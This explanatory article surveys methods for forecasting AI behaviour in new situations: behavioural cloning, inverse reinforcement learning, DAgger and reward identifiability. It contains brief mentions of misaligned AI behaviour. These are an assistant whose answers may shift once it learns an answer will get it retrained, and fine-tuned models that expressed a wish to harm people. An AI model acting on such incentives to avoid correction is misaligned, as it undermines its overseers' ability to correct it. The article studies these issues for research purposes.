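# Predicting AI Behaviour in New Situations: Inferred Goals versus Input–Output Models

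## Two ways to predict what an AI system will do

Predicting an AI system's behaviour means stating in advance what it will do in a given situation, such as which way a robot will turn, which move a game program will make, or whether a chatbot will comply with a request. Developers can test a system in only a limited number of situations before releasing it into many others, so the most important predictions are about situations in which nobody has observed it. An observer can record what the system does with each input and extend the pattern, or infer what goal the system seems to have and predict the action that would serve it. These two methods can agree on every recorded case and still give different predictions for a new one.

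Both methods try to predict the system's *policy*, the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, write a policy as π(d | c), the probability of decision d given c, where c stands for all the inputs the AI receives. To build an *input–output model*, the observer fits a predictor directly to pairs of situation and action, without assuming a goal. To build a *goal-based model*, the observer infers what the system pursues and computes which actions would serve that goal. Bellot and colleagues give the usual argument for inferring goals, which is that if a system behaves as if it had certain goals and beliefs, an observer can make reasonable predictions even for situations too numerous to test.

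Predicting what a system will do is different from doing its task well. A predictor that correctly forecasts a weak chess player's blunders would lose games if it played those moves itself. Prediction is also different from explaining an action afterwards, because an explanation that fits a known action might not have helped anyone predict it.

### Cloning, inverse reinforcement learning, inverse planning

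Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to build an input–output model. The observer records the action an agent took in each of many situations, then trains a classifier or neural network to give those actions high probability. The training uses no information about the purpose of the actions. Engineers mostly use cloning to teach a machine a task by imitation, but the trained model can also be used to predict what the original agent will do. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, describe the usual complaint that cloning needs a lot of data and often overfits to the environment the data came from, because it tries to learn what an agent might do in every possible state.

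Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions whose total the agent is assumed to maximise. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from the reward and searches for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* sets the problem in a Markov decision process, a formal model that lists the states of an environment, the actions available in each state and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The paper names two uses for the inferred reward, acquiring a skill from someone who has it and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. To predict behaviour in a new environment, the observer solves for the policy that maximises the inferred reward there.

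Inverse planning treats the same problem as one of Bayesian inference. The observer lists candidate goals (and, in fuller versions, candidate beliefs), estimates how probable the observed actions would be under each, and uses this to assign each candidate a probability. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand each other. They compare inferring a plan from a movement to vision, which infers a scene from an image. An inverse planner needs fewer observations than a cloned policy, but Jha and colleagues note that it requires heavy computation at the moment of prediction and a set of candidate goals specified by hand.

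### The two formulas

A goal-based model needs a rule that leads from a goal to an action. The rule cannot demand perfection, because one wasteful step would then refute every sensible goal. Most work in this area uses the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the current state, a is an action available in that state, and P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes that action. Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s, meaning how good the resulting state is for the agent's goal, minus a penalty for the action itself. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes exp(β Q) for every available action and divides each result by their sum. β, which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) calls a rationality parameter, sets how reliably the agent takes the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing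 the best action.

Bayes' rule then runs the inference from actions to goals. In the notation of Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, slightly simplified:

P(g | data, w) ∝ P(g) × P(data | g, w)

Here g is a candidate goal and w is the environment, including the positions of walls and objects. P(g) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before watching. P(data | g, w) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if g were the goal, which the observer gets by multiplying the Boltzmann probabilities of the individual steps. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal after watching. To forecast behaviour in a new environment w′, the observer computes the behaviour each goal would produce there and averages these predictions, weighting each by the posterior of its goal.

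### Cheese in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent always starts in the middle of a seven-cell corridor. The cheese has always been at the right end, and the agent has always walked right. Then someone moves the cheese to the left end.

A policy cloned from pairs of position and action predicts "right", because the action in every recorded pair is "right". Adding the cheese's location to the inputs does not help. The location never varied, so the data cannot show whether it matters, and the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

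A goal-based model predicts "left" if the goal is "reach the cheese" and "right" if it is "reach the right end". Both goals fit the record equally well. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. The right-hand end is three steps from the middle cell, so stepping right has Q = −3. Stepping left uses one step and leaves four to go, so it has Q = −5. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives "right" a probability of about 0.88 under either goal, as long as the cheese stays on the right. The likelihoods therefore cancel, and the posterior stays equal to the prior however many walks are observed.

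So the forecast depends on what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who started out 80% confident that the goal was the cheese puts the chance of a left turn at about 73%, and one who started at even odds puts it at 50%. A single step to the left after the cheese has moved multiplies the odds that the goal is the cheese by about 7.4, which is a bigger change than the whole earlier record produced.

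Even when a goal-based model is the right kind to use, it can predict wrongly if it attributes the wrong goal to the agent. In this simple example, if the agent was really heading for the right-hand end, the crude copy predicts the new case correctly and the model that assumes the agent wants the cheese gets it wrong.

### The intentional stance

The philosophical case for predicting by goals comes from Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. A player taking the *physical stance* would trace electrical states through the circuits. A player taking the *design stance* would follow the program's instructions, assuming the machine didn't break down. The best chess computers were already too complicated to predict in either way, even for their designers. But the player could still work out which move would be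 most rational, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the machine had, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*.

Dennett treats the choice of stance as a question of what works. He thinks it beside the point to ask whether the computer "really" has beliefs, since the calculation comes out the same whether we speak of beliefs or of stored information. A repairman facing the same machine will choose a different stance. Predicting from beliefs and goals also doesn't require a record of past behaviour. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes. A cloned policy would have no data to copy in that case.

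Dennett also acknowledges that such predictions are "very precarious". They depend on guesses about the agent's goals and information, and on a standard for the best action. If the agent departs from good design, they can fail in ways one cannot predict from the stance.

A decade later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the procedure in steps. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The essay also makes a stronger claim, that anything whose behaviour this procedure predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. Forecasting can do without that claim, but it relies on the essay's related point that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact, and so can be tested, even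 though people choose whether to adopt it.

The essay also addresses how detailed the predictions can be. The intentional stance will not predict a stock trader's exact orders or a politician's exact words, but it may well predict that the trader will not buy utilities today. In chess, it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. An observer who knows an agent's goal can predict the agent's end point better than the movements that lead to it, whereas a cloned policy is often most accurate when predicting those movements, as long as conditions stay the same.

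### Why any behaviour fits some goal

Dennett himself raises the objection that if we call something an agent whenever we can predict its behaviour from beliefs and desires, everything is an agent. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answers that this gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

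*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy in any Markov environment, there is a reward function that makes the policy optimal. One such function assigns a reward of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes in a state, and −1 to every action it never takes there. The policy then collects a total of 0, and no policy can do better because no reward is above zero. If the policy always picks the same action in each state, it is the only optimal policy.

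In the corridor, this construction gives a reward of 0 for a step to the right and −1 for anything else. It fits the record perfectly, but it only restates the cloned policy as a reward function, so it still predicts "right" when the cheese is on the left. A reward of zero everywhere is even less informative, because it makes every policy optimal. Every system can therefore be described as maximising something, so that description alone doesn't help predict what a system will do.

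A goal description becomes informative when the observer rules out some goals, or at least penalises them. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In their driving example, the features might be speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane, leaving only the weights to infer. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, favour sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, and base a measure of goal-directedness on that preference.

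Baker and colleagues instead use a prior that makes simple goals ("get to the cheese") more probable than complex ones ("get to the cheese by way of this particular spot"). They tested this idea against human judgement by having sixteen people watch animations of a mouse running through a box to its cheese. In one condition the mouse took a direct route every time, and in the other it always ran to an unmarked spot in the middle first. The first run was identical in both conditions, and after it people in both expected the direct route from a new starting point. Those who then saw more detours grew steadily more confident that the next run would contain one, as Bayes' rule with a preference for simple goals would predict. Because the experiment measured how people forecast a cartoon mouse, it supports inverse planning as a description of human prediction but does not show how well the method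 forecasts machines.

Any such restriction may exclude the true goal or give it a very low prior probability. The model will then select the best of the wrong candidates, possibly with high confidence. More observation does not always solve this, because even a completely known policy in one environment is generally consistent with many rewards. Some restriction is still necessary, because without one an observer can explain away any failed prediction by revising the goal. Dennett noticed that people do this habitually. When a prediction about someone fails, we first suppose that they had not heard, or wanted something else, and only much later that they were not being rational.

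### Four kinds of new situation

"New" covers several different changes, and the two kinds of model cope with them differently.

**New states.** The agent meets a configuration that is not in the record, but actions have their usual effects. The moved cheese is an example if the state includes the cheese's position. An input–output model has to extrapolate from the nearest recorded cases. A goal-based model can compute what the agent will do if it has the right goal.

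When the environment's dynamics change, the same actions have different effects, perhaps because a wall has gone up or the floor has become slippery. Baker and colleagues argue that predictors built from state–action pairs fail in this case because the agent's policy will adapt. They review an experiment in which infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. When the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer, a standard sign of surprise, if the circle still took the curved path than if it took a straight one. Infants who had seen the same curved path without an obstacle to jump over looked equally long at both. An inverse planner reproduces this pattern because an unnecessary detour is evidence that taking it is part of the goal.

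Predicting behaviour under new dynamics also involves the agent's *world model*, its explicit or implicit representation of how actions affect outcomes. Bellot and colleagues represent a changed environment as an intervention, which replaces the mechanism behind one or more variables and leaves the rest unchanged. In their example, a medical AI's patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI's prescriptions then depend on how its world model represents the effects of blood pressure, which an observer may not know even if they know the AI's objective perfectly.

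**New options.** The agent gains an action it never had, such as a door in the corridor wall or, for a language model, permission to send email. A cloned policy that chooses among the actions in its record gives the new one zero probability. A goal-based model can score it once the observer knows where it leads, but the Boltzmann rule makes an outcome more probable when a new action merely duplicates an existing way to reach it. If left and right are equally good, the rule gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second door on the left that leads to the same place raises the total probability of going left to two thirds, although nothing the agent cares about has changed.

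**New incentives.** States, actions and effects stay the same, but what the agent stands to gain or lose changes. For example, reaching the cheese now brings an electric shock, or an AI assistant learns that one of its possible answers will cause its developer to retrain it. An input–output model will predict the same behaviour as before if its inputs don't include the change. A goal-based model can represent the change, but the goal "reach the cheese" is no longer enough to predict what the agent will do. The observer also needs to know how much pain the agent will accept for the cheese, and can't learn that from watching it reach the cheese a hundred times without a shock.

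Real deployments mix these. When a company connects a chatbot to its own files and mail accounts, the chatbot faces new states, new options and probably new incentives all at once.

Researchers call a situation *out of distribution* when it differs systematically from earlier ones, but the term is ambiguous because the earlier situations may be those the agent was trained in or those used to fit the predictor. If cheese on the left is new to the observer but familiar to the mouse, the mouse already has a settled policy, and the observer only lacks the data to discover it. If the situation is also new to the agent, its behaviour there was never tested in training, and the goal that summarised its past behaviour may not carry over.

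### Scripts, traits and personas

Some useful descriptions lie between a table of inputs and outputs and a full account of goals and beliefs. One is a *script*, or routine. Jha and colleagues give the example of someone stepping into a crosswalk, whose next few movements an onlooker can predict without knowing where the person is going. Their method has a language model write many small programs that could have produced the observed actions, with a preference for short ones, and then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule. This is inverse planning with programs in place of goals. For the corridor, one such program would be "Step right until you meet a wall", which gives the same prediction as the cloned policy about the moved cheese. Unlike the cloned policy, it would also work unchanged in a corridor of twenty cells.

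A *trait* is a tendency, such as flattering the user, that shows up across many tasks without aiming at any particular outcome. Anthropic's work on *persona vectors* finds patterns of activity inside a language model's neural network that control such traits. This suggests that an observer may be able to measure some traits directly instead of inferring them from behaviour.

A *persona* is a character with its own traits, beliefs and goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Some models that developers trained to write insecure code later expressed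 a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona view can explain the difference, because writing bad code on request is not a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues mostly use the idea to explain results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones, and they say they are unsure how complete the explanation is.

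Large neural networks also blur the main contrast between inferred goals and input–output models. A language model is an input–output model by construction, since it learns only from text. Yet Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that, when predicting the next word, such a model can infer and represent the beliefs and goals of the text's likely writer. Marks and colleagues show a model a story in which Linda, who doesn't know that David wants the same job, asks him to recommend her for it. The model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. It is hard to see how it could do this reliably without representing what David wants.

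A system can represent a goal without having one, so *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) examines a language model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act. For a predictor, representing the goal may be enough. If so, input–output models and goal-based models differ only in how much of the structure of planning the observer builds in and how much the predictor has to learn from data. A network trained on a library of stories about people who want things may have learned a good deal of that structure, while one that has seen only one agent in one corridor has had no chance to learn any of it.

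## Theory: errors of copied policies outside the training data

In the corridor, the cloned policy met an unfamiliar situation because someone moved the cheese, but a cloned policy that acts for many steps in a row can also get into one through its own actions. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and that one prediction has no effect on the next case. That holds for a program that labels photographs, since a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph. But a cloned driver that steers slightly too far left will next see the road from slightly too far left. If the human driver never strayed there, the recordings contain no example of steering back, so the cloned driver is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from anything in the data.

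### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how large this effect can be. Suppose a task lasts T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the clone's action differs from the expert's with probability ε in the states the expert visits. (The "expert" in this literature is whoever supplied the recordings, skilled or not.) If mistakes didn't affect later inputs, the clone would make εT of them on average. Because they do, the clone's total loss can exceed the expert's by an amount of the order of εT².

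The argument is short. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar states, and the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that, the training data put no limit on how badly it behaves, so assume the worst, that every step from there on costs 1. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

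ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is roughly half of εT². The full εT² arises if ε is an average over the whole task and all the error falls on the first step, where a mistake is most expensive.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10. If the error is spread evenly over the steps, the worst case is an average of about 5 wrong steps per run. The clone still completes about 90% of runs without a mistake. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake in the other runs and gets about 50 steps wrong in each, on average.

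### DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The trainer first clones the expert, then lets the clone act and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action they would have taken there. The trainer adds these pairs to the data, trains a new clone on all the data, and repeats. After a few rounds, the data cover the states that the clone's mistakes lead to.

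The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over next. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a mistake can't be undone, and the guarantee is then no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even one that interacts with the expert.

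Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so karts can fall off. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. They also cloned a planner that plays Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no data on standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger fixed this too, because the clone often got stuck during training and the planner labelled those situations with the moves that would free it.

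### Predicting one step or simulating many

These results concern cloned policies that act, and do not necessarily apply to one used only to predict another agent. If the observer gives the policy the agent's actual state at each step and asks only for the next action, wrong predictions don't affect later states, and the errors add up to εT. To predict the agent's actions a hundred steps ahead, the observer has to feed each predicted action into a model of the environment and predict again from the resulting state. The errors then compound as they do for a clone that acts.

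Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that shows the difference. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it, and errs with probability ε when that item is correct. If it has to work from its own previous prediction instead, the expected number of mistakes over T items can be

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

With the same figures as before, this comes to about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 when the same model is given the correct items.

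Both uses occur with AI systems. Predicting a coding agent's next command from its log is one-step prediction, and so is forecasting whether a chatbot will refuse a given request. But predicting before release what an agent will do over a long task requires simulation, because there is no log to read yet. Simulation is therefore the more important use for forecasting agents in new situations, and compounding error is an obstacle to it. One-step prediction can also be unreliable if the agent enters unfamiliar states, because ε was measured on familiar ones and may be much higher elsewhere.

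A goal-based model can also make errors when it simulates an agent, but they don't necessarily grow in the same way. If the model has inferred the right goal but puts the agent in the wrong cell of the corridor, it still predicts that the agent will head for the cheese from there. Only experiments that test both kinds of predictor on the same agents can show how often this helps.

An observer with access to the AI system can also use DAgger's method. They run a simulation with the predictor, put the real system into the states the simulation reaches, and record what the system does. This is easier with software than with a human driver, but it works only for states the observer can reproduce.

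### The brake light

A clone can also predict held-out recordings almost perfectly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) presents a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but the network that sees the dashboard drives worse on the road despite having more information, because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

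*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the mistake using probabilities. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. But P(brake | do(light on)), the probability that the driver brakes if someone else switches the light on, is the ordinary probability of braking, which is low. Cloning estimates the first probability. Once the clone is driving, no human driver turns the light on by braking, so nothing prompts the clone to start braking.

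de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs in several standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions better and scored worse when it played. They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in a near-photorealistic video game. A clone that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

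The brake-light network would look like a good one-step predictor of the human driver. Braking lasts for many frames, and the network would predict it correctly in all but the first, because the light is already on. But it would miss the start of braking, which is what an onlooker most wants to know. So a high average accuracy on recorded behaviour can hide a complete failure to predict changes in behaviour. De Haan and colleagues propose solving this by intervention. They train one network that can work from any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions, or by trying the subsets out in the environment. An observer can similarly test an AI system by changing one detail of its input and checking whether its action changes.

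In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found related failures in a driving simulator. Their clone learned from ten hours of driving by a program that knew the position of everything in the town. The table gives the percentage of routes the clone finished without a collision.

| Traffic | Familiar town and weather | New town and weather |
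|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | 97 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 24 |

Codevilla and colleagues trained cloned driving policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recordings, and got their best results in most conditions with 10. More data often hurt partly because of what they call the inertia problem. A car that is standing still in one frame is nearly always standing still in the next, so the clone learned to associate low speed with staying still, and sometimes stopped and never set off again. The share of routes that failed this way rose with the amount of data. Two clones trained on the same recordings with different random seeds also failed in different ways, with one hitting other vehicles more often and the other more often stopping until time ran out.

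These networks were small by current standards, and their scores are out of date. The difference between seeds still matters, though, because it means that knowing exactly what data a clone had learned from was not enough to predict how it would fail.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that cloning is a poor method for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions the length of the task drops out. The clone must learn by maximising the probability it gives to the expert's actions, as language models do. The set of policies it can represent must include the expert's own, a condition called realisability. The same parameters must serve at every step, so that a longer task doesn't mean more to learn. And the total reward for the task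 must stay within a fixed range R, however long the task is. If the expert is also deterministic, then with n recorded runs the clone falls short of the expert by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear. If the reward builds up step by step, so that R grows with T, the loss grows in proportion to T and not to T².

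The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The clone and the expert do the same thing until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same on the expert's path as on the clone's. That chance can be measured on the expert's path, where there are data. As calculated earlier, a clone with ε = 0.001 still goes wrong in about one run in ten, and each of those runs can still turn out very badly. But the number of recordings needed to reduce that rate to one in a hundred doesn't increase with the length of the run.

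Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, asking the expert for more labels, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement. If the expert's choices are partly random, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of n. When rewards also build up step by step, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

Realisability is the hard condition to meet when predicting an AI system, because a small predictor usually can't represent a much larger network's policy exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies what happens without realisability, when errors can again grow with sequence length. In principle, some algorithm can always avoid this growth, but computationally efficient algorithms can only reduce it to a limited extent.

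Copying errors are even worse when actions are continuous. A clone can match a chess move or a word exactly, but it can only approximate a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away. Their proof uses two possible worlds that cannot be distinguished using the recordings. Any smooth, deterministic clone that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them, so that small errors compound. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually performed better than every learned policy.

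Inferring a reward from the recordings doesn't avoid this result unless the learner can also interact with the environment. Knowing how actions affect the system does avoid it, at least in principle, so this favours goal-based models only when the observer also has a good model of the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues found other ways to avoid it, including recordings that cover a wider range of states and policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking).

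### Robots with unlimited data

Even unlimited data may not remove these problems. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) tested this with simulated robot arms and a scripted demonstrator that could produce unlimited new recordings. On two tasks, clones that looked at the scene before every action failed almost completely, while clones that looked once and then carried out 25 actions without looking again did well.

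A clone that decides less often has fewer chances to make errors that compound, but this seems to explain only part of chunking's benefit. A clone that chose a new action at every step, using a view of the scene up to nine steps old, also did well, though not as well as chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) likewise reports that policies acting on delayed observations can match chunking, and in many settings beat it. Park and Levine suggest that demonstrators follow plans, which a clone that sees only the current moment can't represent. Giving the clone a record of recent moments, which should solve this, lowered the prediction error but could make the robot perform worse, as in the 2019 driving experiments.

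They also trained clones on inputs that held identical information and differed only in scale, for example with positions multiplied by ten. Errors on both training and held-out data were almost indistinguishable across the clones, but their success at the task differed substantially because they behaved differently in the states they reached by themselves. An observer who chooses between two predictors by their accuracy on held-out records could likewise miss differences in how well they predict behaviour in new situations.

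Recordings of recoveries still help large robot policies. *RePO-VLA* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, partly on expert corrections of the robot's own failures. The model's success rate at folding a towel rose from 30% to 60% when the recovery data doubled, and to 70% when it doubled again.

### Fine-tuning language models

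Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on examples of good responses, is behavioural cloning with words as actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, notes that imitation doesn't teach a model what to do when no example fits. The problem is most serious for agents that take many steps. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the εT² argument to web-browsing agents trained on examples from a stronger model. These examples show the states the stronger model reached rather than the states the agents reach themselves.

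DAgger also works for LLM agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software bugs. Each small model, the student, took turns with a teacher within a task, and the teacher labelled every step. The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, beating the best other training method in the comparison by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points.

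Developers can also infer a reward from the examples and train the model to maximise it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a model trained this way can depart from the examples while still serving the intent behind them. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the two methods are closely related. One form of inverse reinforcement learning minimises the average over the examples of

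λ (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′))² − log π(a | s)

Here s is the text so far, a is the next word or word fragment, s′ is the text with a added, v estimates the remaining reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The last term is ordinary cloning, and it is the only term left when λ is zero. The bracket is, up to scale, the reward for a implied by the policy. It links each choice to what follows, and squaring it penalises large implied rewards. On school mathematics problems and summaries, this method gave slightly better accuracy or quality than cloning, and more varied answers.

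Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared the methods with different amounts of data. GPT-5.1 wrote the example responses, some for adults and some for children. The inferred reward could depend on only eight features of a response, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topics. Another model judged each trained model's answers against those of the original 3-billion-parameter model. The figures are the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties.

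| Training method | 500 examples | 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| Inferred reward | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| Cloning, then inferred reward | 65.5 | 85.8 |

The inferred reward did better with few examples and cloning did better with many, which fits the idea that assuming a goal makes up for missing data. However, the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the judge scored the quality of the answers, not how well they predicted what GPT-5.1 would have written. Wiliński and colleagues also tried rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness scores equally instead of inferring a reward. After cloning on 4,000 examples, this lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, whereas the inferred reward, whose features included the same two scores, raised it.

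## Theory: when an inferred reward carries over to a new environment

Ng and Russell, who set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, argued that a reward function is the most succinct description of a task and so should transfer best to new conditions. The goal "get to the cheese" stays the same in every maze, while the best action in each cell depends on the walls. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from finance. A forecaster can't assess the effect of a Tobin tax (a tax on financial transactions) just from how investors trade without one, and needs to know what they want from trading.

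This argument only works if the observer has found the right reward, and behaviour in one environment is often not enough to identify it, even when all the candidates are fairly sensible.

### Two rewards with the same behaviour

One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

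Here s′ is the state that follows s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Under the new reward, the agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. After discounting, the gain and the loss cancel. Over an endless run, the only term left is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy loses this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

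For example, suppose a mouse starts in a box with two levers. The left lever opens a room with cheese in it and the right lever opens an empty room. The mouse then stays in that room for good. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are two possible rewards:

- The cheese reward is 1 for each step in the cheese room and 0 for everything else.
- The lever reward is 9 for pressing the left lever and 0 for everything else.

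Under the cheese reward, pressing left is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and pressing right is worth 0. The values are the same under the lever reward. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives "left" a probability of more than 99.9% under both rewards, so an observer could never tell them apart by watching. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with Φ = 10 for the cheese room and 0 elsewhere. The shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 for pressing left and subtracts 10 − 9 = 1 for each step in the cheese room, which turns the cheese reward into the lever reward.

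Then someone swaps the wiring, so that the right lever opens the cheese room.

| Wiring | Cheese reward: value of left, right | Lever reward: value of left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 0 | 9, 0 |
| Swapped | 0, 9 | 9, 0 |

The two rewards now give opposite forecasts, each with more than 99.9% confidence.

Potential shaping alone would not make the forecasts disagree. If the bonus of 9 were for arriving in the cheese room, it would move to the right lever along with the cheese. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping in the form above, which includes s′, preserves an agent's preferences under all dynamics. But under the original wiring, pressing left always led to the cheese, so we can't tell from the record whether the bonus is for pressing left or for arriving in the cheese room. They call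 this second ambiguity *S′-redistribution*. It changes how much reward goes with each possible next state but keeps the average reward of each action the same under the current dynamics.

### New dynamics and new discount factors

Skalse and Abate prove that, for an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If the agent always takes a best action, even more rewards fit, because its behaviour doesn't show how much worse the other actions are. For a Boltzmann agent, the ambiguity is harmless for forecasts about the environment where the observer watched the agent, because all the rewards that fit rank the policies there in the same order.

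The guarantee disappears if the dynamics change in even one state. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they are exact opposites. Two rewards that both fit the old behaviour can be at a distance of 1 in the new environment, however small the change in dynamics.

A tiny change in the environment can change the forecast. Suppose the mouse loses 90 when it presses the left lever and gains 11 for each step in the cheese room. Under the original wiring, pressing left is worth −90 + 99 = 9, the same as before. If each lever instead opens the wrong room one time in twenty, left is worth −90 + 0.95 × 99 = 4.05 and right is worth 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, so the forecast switches to the right lever. With the simple cheese reward, the values would be 8.55 and 0.45, and the forecast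 would stay the same.

The theorem covers every possible reward function, including the first of these, which few observers would take seriously. It therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't estimate how often forecasts will fail. Skalse and Abate suggest that an analysis limited to likely rewards, such as simple or sparse ones, might give better results, but their findings are only preliminary.

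A change in the discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose the mouse gets a drink worth 5 as it presses the right lever. With γ = 0.9, the cheese reward and the lever reward both make pressing left worth 9 and pressing right worth 5. If the mouse becomes less patient, so that γ falls to 0.5, the cheese is worth only 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. A mouse with the cheese reward will now take the drink, but one with the lever reward will still press left. Skalse and Abate prove that no change in the discount factor is small enough to be safe, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next.

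### Averaging the rewards that fit

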